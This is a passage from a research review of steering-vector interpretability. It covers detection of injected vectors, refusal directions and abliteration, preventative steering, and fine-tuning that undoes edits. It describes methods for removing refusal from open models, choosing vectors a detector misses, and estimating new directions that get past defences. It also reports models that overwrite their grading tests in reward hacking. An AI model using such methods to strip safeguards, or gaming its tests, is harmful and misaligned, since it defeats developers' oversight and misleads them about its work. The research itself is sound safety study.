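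Training affects whether a model reports what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to the injected vector and suppress later features that promote the answer "no". The base model, which had only been pretrained, reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse may therefore also teach it to deny noticing injections.

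Smaller models can locate an injection too. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters which position it was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the models had no text of their own to read. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below chance. Asking for a position also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, since *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made small models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions by the same amount as to questions about the injection.

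### Detecting steering without resisting it

Detecting steering reliably doesn't make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector was present and which concept it stood for. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models gave false alarms on unsteered inputs.

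Rivera and Africa explain why such training can work by treating steering as a signal against the ordinary variation in activations. Under a simplified statistical model, the strength of that signal is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where α and v are the steering strength and vector as before, and Σ describes how activations normally vary and covary between prompts. If v has length 1 and activations vary independently along it with standard deviation σ, this simplifies to α/σ. A push of 2 is easy to detect where σ is 0.5, because the ratio is 4. Where σ is 4, the ratio is only 0.5, and the push is lost in normal variation.

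The formula predicts a sharp rise in detection as steering gets stronger. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The model detected vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in its training but missed nearly all others, even when they had the same length. Someone who knew how the model had been trained could therefore choose vectors it would miss.

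The researchers tested resistance by steering five of the models towards a plausible wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model gave that wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
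| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer by this measure after training, but the original models' lower scores partly reflect incoherence rather than resistance. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer more often.

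The researchers also steered Qwen 32B towards complying with harmful requests. The trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength they tested. Much of this gap existed before steering, when the trained version complied with 23% of the requests and the original with 1%.

The fine-tuning itself may have made Gemma more vulnerable to steering. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on grade-school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The results therefore show that a model can learn to report steering very accurately without learning to counteract it, but they don't show that detecting steering makes a model more vulnerable to it.

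This makes sense because the models were trained to say whether a vector was present, but not to answer correctly despite one. Rivera and Africa found that later layers in Gemma gradually rotate the effects of different vectors towards a shared direction, which the model then uses for its report. They suggest that this signal doesn't feed back to cancel the vector's effect on the rest of the answer.

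In Llama's restarts, by contrast, the model partly recovers without necessarily detecting the steering. But McKenzie and colleagues tested only harmless distractions, so they don't know whether a model would recover from steering towards harmful content, or away from it. Recovery may be less likely when the steered text still looks like a reasonable answer. When a model reads its own text, a plausible wrong fact is much harder to detect than a paragraph about body positions in response to a question about probability.

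## Refusal with one internal handle or many

Refusal is a direct test of whether a safety behaviour can survive an intervention. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with a model's weights can try to undo that training. One edit removes refusal if it depends on a single direction in the residual stream, but removing one direction may change very little if several can each produce refusal.

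### One direction in 13 chat models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they projected the resulting direction out of the residual stream, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and responded that yoga could be dangerous. People now use the same kind of edit, known as abliteration, to remove refusal from open models.

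The edit worked less well on Llama 2 when the model had its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The edited 70B model complied with 62.9% of 159 harmful requests without the system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so it could still avoid complying after the edit removed the direction. Three Qwen models complied with 75% to 84% either way. Llama 2's prompt contains safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording alone didn't explain the difference.

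Removing a refusal direction also works better on some later models than on others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested three in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Even where one direction controls refusal, many components may write to it. In OLMo-3, the strongest attention head supplied about 12% of the heads' refusal-specific output, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Removing any one head would probably do little, while removing the direction removes all of their contributions to it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that, in four models, 28% to 48% of the relevant components could reproduce at least 88% of the steering effect. In two of those models, the remaining components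 could still produce 18% and 35% of the effect.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are too vague, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

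Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. At the strength chosen for Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between the directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary by direction. For example, one made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say that it didn't understand.

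Removing the directions gave different results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing, on a test set that combined the different kinds of request.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One direction computed from all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

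Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result, with a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. The removal results aren't entirely consistent, though. Joad and colleagues report that removing the direction for harmful requests made safety refusals collapse, but in the pooled test, removing it stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and 14.1% of Llama's.

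Prakash and colleagues (2026) found "hydra" refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. These resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Adding and removing are different tests

Two invented networks show why counting causes by counting directions is hard. Each represents a request by two numbers, both 2 for a harmful request and both 0 for a harmless one. The summing network refuses if the numbers add up to more than 3. The either-or network refuses if at least one number is above 1, so it has two separate triggers.

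| Edit | Summing network | Either-or network |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4 to one number, harmless request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Set one number to zero, harmful request | Complies | Refuses |
| Remove the average harmful-minus-harmless direction, harmful request | Complies | Complies |

Adding to either number induces refusal in both networks, so successful steering doesn't show whether refusal has one cause or two. Setting only one number to zero does show this, but removing the average direction doesn't, because that direction includes both numbers and removing it sets both to zero. Refusal may therefore have more than one cause even when a single-direction edit succeeds, and the success of Joad and colleagues' mixed direction doesn't prove that there is a common core.

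The opposite mistake is also possible. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions, where every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

induces refusal when added and suppresses it when removed. The b's are directions at right angles to one another. But the summing network has a two-dimensional cone as well. Any mixture of its two numbers passes both tests, although the network makes its decision from one sum.

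Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. So they looked for directions that stay unaffected when a researcher removes the others, a property they call representational independence. They found several and concluded that refusal has multiple distinct mechanisms. This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, but it still concerns what the model represents more than how it decides. In the summing network, for example, setting one number to zero leaves the other unchanged, even though the network adds them together.

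A direction can also carry information that the model barely uses. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a direction that captured 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral text. Swapping activations between matched requests shifted the model's internal refusal signal, but swapping them along this direction alone reproduced only 3% of that shift. Similarly, many different edits may be able to create a behaviour, even if the original model doesn't use all the parts they change to produce it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which neurons to edit. The two sets of neurons overlapped by only 3% to 6%, but editing either set could install refusal.

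How researchers remove a direction also affects the result. Editing OLMo-3's weights eliminated refusal in the test above. When Reblitz-Richardson instead projected the direction out of the activations at one layer, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. Removing random directions did not change which requests it refused. Someone who tried only this method might conclude that the model was resisting the edit.

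### How many directions an edit needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, with little gain from adding more. This measures control over the behaviour rather than the number of its causes. They counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent.

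A single direction was enough for refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Different ways of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. This fits the evidence that a single push can move an activation from the compliance basin to the refusal basin.

The researchers then instructed the models to refuse every request, including a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing five directions barely affected this refusal in Llama. In Qwen, removing them reduced refusals but also made the text incoherent. Removing the direction for harmful requests did little in either model.

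The two kinds of refusal may therefore have different internal causes. But the researchers computed the safety directions from prompts and the general ones from completed answers, so the method could explain part of the difference. The instruction to refuse also stays in the prompt, where the model can keep attending to it, which may be why it was hard to override. Llama 2's system prompt may have been hard to override for the same reason.

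### The disagreement over GPT-OSS-20B

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to decide whether to refuse. Two studies of OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B seem to disagree about whether removing one direction stops it from refusing.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested. On 487 held-out requests, GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% or 7.0%, depending on the direction removed. Reblitz-Richardson, however, found no single direction that could coherently remove the model's refusals on a varied set of held-out requests.

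| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to find the direction | Ones the model consistently refused or answered | A training set covering many categories |
| Main test | 24 requests that all four models normally refuse | Held-out requests from many categories |
| Measure | Compliance score from 0 to 1, including how specific and convincing the answer is | Share of refusals that became coherent compliance |
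| Broken output | Unfinished answers score 0 | Incoherent answers don't count |
| Direction from the end of the prompt | Average score 0.56, with 39.9% of answers unfinished | 4% |
| Direction averaged over the chain of thought | Average score 0.52, with 4.1% unfinished | 88% stopped refusing, but only because the text became incoherent |

The measures explain some of the conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a request as refused when the average score of its answers was below 0.4. If six of ten answers comply fully and four never finish, the average is 0.6, so the request counts as no longer refused even though the edit broke the model in four of the ten cases. This is roughly what happened with the direction from the end of the prompt. Only 60% of its answers finished, and the overall average was 0.56, so the finished answers must have averaged about 0.94.

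A stricter coherence filter can't resolve the whole conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the direction from the end of the prompt made many answers incoherent, while removing the chain-of-thought direction did so for few. Reblitz-Richardson saw incoherence with the chain-of-thought direction and almost no effect with the end-of-prompt direction. The studies probably removed substantially different directions, despite describing them similarly. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used some of their held-out requests to choose the layer for each direction, which may have made their results look better. Testing both sets of directions with the same requests and scoring would separate these explanations.

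In both studies, the edit worked imperfectly. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removal typically reduced the four models' performance on math, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The chain of thought may be part of why the edit works imperfectly. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision to refuse often formed gradually over many sentences, and when the researchers held the chain of thought constant, the outcome hardly varied. The model may therefore still refuse based on its own reasoning after an edit has weakened the initial signal, but neither study tested this.

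### Spreading refusal on purpose

Developers can try to create redundancy through training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests why refusal is often so concentrated. In OLMo-2 1B, training on the first words of refusals moved activations along the refusal direction. If most refusals in the training data open with the same words, most updates push activations the same way. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions, so removing one direction had less effect. The paper cautions that varied wording alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

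Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models to spread refusal over more of the answer, so that it depended less on the first few tokens. They report that removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in these models, compared with 70% to 80% in models without the training.

That benefit may not hold against other attacks. *INSEP* (2026) points out that such defences protect against removing one estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model. An attacker can then estimate a new direction from the defended model. Attacks that use more information about the activations than their average have also removed refusal where the standard edit failed.

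Newer models have not become consistently harder to edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models with their predecessors, using four methods for removing refusal. On the prompts used to tune the edits, two methods left more refusals in the newer models on average, and two left slightly fewer. The comparison also depends on how researchers count refusals. For one edited version of Gemma 4 31B, a search for typical refusal phrases found refusals in 22.3% of answers, while a classifier found them in 0.6%.

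Spreading refusal can have drawbacks. *INSEP* proposes training a model so that harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the refusal direction, which would probably also make monitors that use this direction to flag harmful requests less accurate. Entangling refusal with other abilities would also make it harder to adjust without affecting them. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training of this kind, removing the refusal direction cut accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. A developer who only wanted the model to stop refusing harmless requests might have to accept a similar loss.

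### The same protection for unwanted behaviour

These defences can also protect undesirable behaviour. If a model has learned to flatter users and several directions can each produce the flattery, a developer who removes one of them will face the same redundancy that protects refusal from an attacker. The refusal to explain nuclear fission is a mild example, because it was useless to the user and removing five directions still didn't correct it cleanly.

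Unwanted behaviour could also end up spread over many directions without anyone intending it. If varied examples spread refusal over more directions, they would probably do the same for a bad habit that a model picks up in many different contexts. Researchers haven't tested this directly. A developer who finds such a habit has other options, including retraining the model, but people who want to remove refusal from an open-weight model can retrain it too.

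A correction can also look complete when it isn't. In Joad and colleagues' pooled test, removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually left most refusals in place. A developer who removes a direction for flattery should therefore test the edited model on kinds of flattery that weren't used to find that direction, then search the model for a new direction that still produces flattery.

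## Training a model during or after an intervention

In the cases described so far, the model compensates for an edit while its weights stay fixed. Further training can instead build the compensation into the weights.

### How gradient descent offsets a fixed push

Take an invented model whose output is b + c, where b is learned and c is a fixed amount of steering. The output measures how much of a trait, such as flattery, the model shows compared with its training data. The target is therefore 0, and training reduces the squared error

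L = (b + c)².

The slope of L with respect to b is 2(b + c), and gradient descent moves b a small step against that slope:

b ← b − 2η(b + c),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose b starts at 0, η is 0.25, and a developer suppresses the trait with c = −1. Then b rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1. The output is back at 0, so the suppression now achieves nothing. If the developer turns it off, the output jumps to +1, and the model shows more of the trait than it would have without any suppression. With c = +1, the signs reverse.

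| Steering during training (c) | Learned value (b) | Output with steering on | Output with steering off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Nothing in this model detects the steering. Each update reduces the error, and c is part of the error.

Training can't offset a projection in the same way. Projecting a direction out sets the activation along it to zero whatever b is, so changing b doesn't affect the output and the slope is zero. Training can restore the behaviour only by using another direction or writing the signal again in a later layer.

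### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the c = +1 case in a method called preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that shows the trait. Because the vector supplies the trait, the model can fit the data without learning the trait as strongly in its weights. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

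Suppose the data show the trait at level 4 and b starts at 0. The error is now (b + c − 4)². Ordinary training, with c = 0, moves b to 4. With c = 4, the error is already zero, so b stays at 0. With c = 6, b falls to −2. In general, b ends at 4 − c, wherever it started.

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on a mixture of flattering and ordinary answers while adding a sycophancy feature at various positive and negative strengths, then removed the feature. In the largest model, a strength of +5 left about 33% of answers sycophantic, compared with about 86% after ordinary fine-tuning. Modest negative strengths left more sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning did. Adding the same feature to a finished model made it more sycophantic, so the effect reversed when the weights could adapt to the feature. However, at higher strengths, random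 features reduced sycophancy in the largest model just as much. The evidence for this particular feature comes from lower strengths, where reversing the sign made more difference for it than for the random features.

Preventative steering can also do less damage than steering a finished model. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Either kind of steering could return hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training. When they fine-tuned the model on ordinary medical answers instead, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their starting levels, as expected from the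 example when the data don't contain the trait.

### Where the simple account falls short

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examined the training signal directly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice, and an AI judge scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 for "evil". The model scored 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with preventative steering at a strength of 2.

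Without steering, the training signal pushed activations towards the evil vector, but at a steering strength of 2 it pushed them away. The direction reversed between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, close to where the vector most improved the model's predictions of the training text. Past that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so training counteracts it.

This also helps explain how preventative steering can remove a trait the model already has, since b in the example ends at the same value wherever it starts. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on the same data. Its score was 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

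But according to the example, a strength of 1, which is past the switch, should prevent the trait entirely, and the model still scored 63.3. At a strength of 2, the trained model's own activations lay further from the evil direction than the original model's did, yet the trained model was much more evil. When the researchers instead deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector, without any steering, the model scored 89.6 after one round of training, compared with 90.0 normally. The model can evidently learn much of the trait along other directions.

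A vector supplied during training doesn't always leave the model with less of a behaviour, either. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) steered models towards the reference answers while training on them. With the vector removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 64.1% of grade-school math problems, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The simple account predicts the opposite, because the weights should have learned less. Adding the vector back at inference removed the gain. The vector was meant to make unfamiliar reference answers look more like the model's own, which may help the model learn other parts of the task. Task accuracy also isn't a single trait that one direction adds or removes.

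### Side effects and rival methods

Preventing one trait can interfere with learning another. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether a model could learn the harmless style without the malice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, and preventative steering at a strength of 2 cut this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

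The method can also change safety behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied it to three models during fine-tuning on hallucinated answers. At the highest strength, the models still scored between 70% and 95% for hallucination, but the success rate of attacks on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 39 and 85 percentage points in the other two models. Much of this drop may come from restoring refusal behaviour that the fine-tuning data seem to have weakened. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in Llama-3.1-8B it raised attack success from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run. Hallucination fell much less here than in Chen and Arditi's work, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered one layer rather than all of them.

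Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the training prompts, which tell the model to show the unwanted trait. The developer later leaves that instruction out. In Grant and colleagues' main comparison, inoculation prompting prevented evil about as well as preventative steering did, with a score of 31.6, but it barely reduced evil that the model had already learned. One fixed prompt worked better than three in rotation, but for an existing trait it still worked much less well than steering.

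Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training. This changes the activations and also stops the training signal from passing through those directions. Its developers later tested the two effects separately in two models. In one model, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, changing the activations alone had no effect, but blocking the training signal alone gave most of the full method's benefit.

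In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in nine tests, each with one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. They also introduced a new method, in which they first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task, and discard the first.

On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs than CAFT, and the new adapters did better still, although the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The choice of method mattered more for traits that a prompt can't easily produce, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods for these traits, while preventative steering worked in two of three tests and the adapters worked in all three.

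Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers. A model could seem well behaved until its prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt told it not to be evil. The researchers found no new triggers from the basic version of the adapter.

### Steering written into the weights

Developers can also build steering into a model before they release it. A component writes to the residual stream by multiplying its internal values by a matrix W. Projecting a direction d of length 1 out of that output is the same as changing the matrix to

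W′ = W − d(dᵀW).

An edit to the model's weights needs no extra code when the model runs, but later training can alter those weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how well such edits last in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal and another strengthened a direction for brief answers. The first edit removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models, and reduced it by amounts that varied between layers in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B.

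They then trained the edited models in two ways, without trying to undo the edits. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning used a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
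|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning reversed 69% of the edit's effect and reinforcement learning reversed 2%. The two kinds of training also used different data and learning rates, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally reverses less of an edit. Glass and colleagues think the refusals in OpenOrca, of which there were only about 260, caused the recovery, but they didn't test this by varying the number.

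SOLAR's apparently complete recovery comes partly from the training data. The same fine-tuning raised refusal in the unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%, while the edited model reached only 62%, so the edit was probably still having some effect.

The brevity edit lasted better on average. It shortened answers from 108 tokens to 61, and they averaged 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, though, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while Qwen lost about 70% of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

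### Was the edit erased?

Glass and colleagues then checked whether fine-tuning had restored the original weights. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by fine-tuning, the share of the edit that fine-tuning cancelled is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖².

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, and ‖E‖² is ⟨E, E⟩. The share is 100% if fine-tuning exactly reverses the edit. It averaged 0.09% over 20 runs and never exceeded 0.79%, even where most of the refusals had come back.

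They conclude that the behaviour returned through other pathways, and say the models appear to route around the edit. But they didn't trace those pathways, so they can't say whether training built new circuits or reused existing ones, such as backup components that fine-tuning can strengthen. They also didn't remove the refusal direction again to test whether the recovered refusals still depended on it.

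The weight measurements suggest that the original direction may matter more than this conclusion implies. Along a random direction, fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.5% of their original size, so it was unlikely to fully undo a large edit, but these small changes were enough to bring back refusal. The changes along the edited direction were about three times as large as those along random ones. If they responded mainly to harmful requests, they could carry a new refusal signal along the old direction while leaving the edit almost intact. In Qwen and SOLAR, the two models that recovered the most, the edit was only partial, so training could also have strengthened the remaining signal.

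### Keeping reward hacking out of a model

Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, point out that researchers have studied interventions less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. The b + c example may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because it assumes a fixed target. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. Steering it towards reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended) could therefore produce more successful hacks, which training would then reward.

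Wu and Tang (2026) tried suppression instead in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models on coding problems and let them overwrite the tests that graded their code. Without any intervention, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. They then repeated the training while projecting out activation towards a "shortcut" direction whenever the models generated answers. The final rates were still 72.3% and 53.4%. Wu and Tang attribute this to the weights being free to route around the blocked direction, but didn't look for another route. The projection may just have let some hacks through, which training then rewarded.

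Wu and Tang got better results by using the same direction as a detector. When they reduced the reward for answers with high shortcut scores, the hacking rates fell to 24.9% and 15.1%. This method adds nothing to the activations that the weights could learn to offset, although training could in principle favour hacks with low shortcut scores.

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to confine hacking to a part of the model that the developer could delete. The method was gradient routing, which directs the updates from selected examples into a chosen part of the network. The researcher gave Qwen3-4B two adapters, one to keep and one to discard, and used a steering vector to decide which answers were hacks. The vector came from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, so the answers produced during training did not need labels.

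The model hacked 32.3% of the time after ordinary training and never after routing, but routing with a vector for vampires versus werewolves also gave a rate of zero. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks into the training data, while all the honest attempts came from the model itself, so almost any meaningful vector could separate the two groups by their origin.

Once the model produced all of its own answers, the vectors could no longer identify hacks reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect and false alarms count more than misses, none of the vectors made without labels scored above 0.5, and a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

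The researcher then dropped the routing and used the contrast between hacking and honest solutions to set the adapters' starting weights, hoping that hacking would develop in the adapter that would later be deleted. Deleting that adapter cut hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. With the starting directions reversed, the final model still hacked only 22% of the time, so most of the improvement may not depend on the right direction. The evaluations used 32 problems, too few to conclude much from the difference between 19.5% and 22%.

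### Erased, offset or bypassed

When a behaviour returns after training, there are at least three possible explanations. Training may have erased an edit to the weights, learned an opposing push, or found a path that avoids the edited direction. These make different predictions:

| | Edit still in place? | Activation along the direction | Effect of projecting the direction out again |
|---|---|---|---|
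| Erased edit | No | Back to normal | Behaviour disappears |
| Offset edit | Yes | Back to normal | Behaviour disappears |
| New path | Yes | Still altered | Little change |

Glass and colleagues measured only the first of these. That result is evidence against erasure, but it doesn't distinguish an offset from a new path. To tell them apart, a researcher would record activations along the refusal direction while the fine-tuned model reads harmful requests, then project the direction out at every layer. If the model still refuses, the researcher would look for a new direction and test whether removing it stops the refusals. Training could also do both, restoring part of the old signal and building a new path.

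Researchers can test for an offset more directly with an additive steering vector, because they can switch it off. If the weights have learned to oppose the vector, removing it should make the behaviour overshoot in the direction opposite to the steering. The right comparison is a model that had the same training without steering, since the training data alone can change the behaviour, as it did in SOLAR.

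## Game-playing agents in mazes, Sokoban and chess

An agent in a game can correct its course after every move, which makes failed edits harder to interpret. If a steered agent still reaches its usual destination, it may have recovered from the edit, or the edit may never have influenced the decision.

### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

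Each layer of this network consists of channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 channels were active around the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

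They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each move along the shortest path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. The score is based on the probability of each move along the direct path, not the chance of reaching the square. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7, but the agent follows the whole path only 2.8% of the time. It may still arrive after a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count those routes, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent corrects its course.

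The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. The unedited agent was also less likely to visit those squares, and the edits raised the score at every distance, so the weaker effect may not mean that the agent's old goal was counteracting the edits. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the agent's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner worked when they added it but not when they subtracted it.

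Such one-sided effects don't necessarily mean that the network resists. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding it may just strengthen a signal that is already strong enough. The vector also worked in another maze only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it can fail there even if the network isn't compensating.

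### Choosing between several targets

In a follow-up, a researcher trained a smaller network on a game where the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researcher then removed the locks and put one item in each arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

Vectors for particular items, like the cheese vector, steered this agent poorly. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer worked much better. With +4.8, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it took the red key first 52% of the time. The network seems to use the same channels for every item, but at different levels of activation. This would explain why a uniform shift could change the target when a vector for one item could not. But it was hard to predict which item a given shift would select.

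In these channels, strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has yet to visit, and the activations rise towards zero once the agent collects the item there. When the researcher set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, the agent always went to the fourth. Zero is within the channels' normal range, so this result is less likely to depend on off-distribution activations than the results from the large shifts.

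### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with three recurrent layers, which carry memory from one move to the next. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

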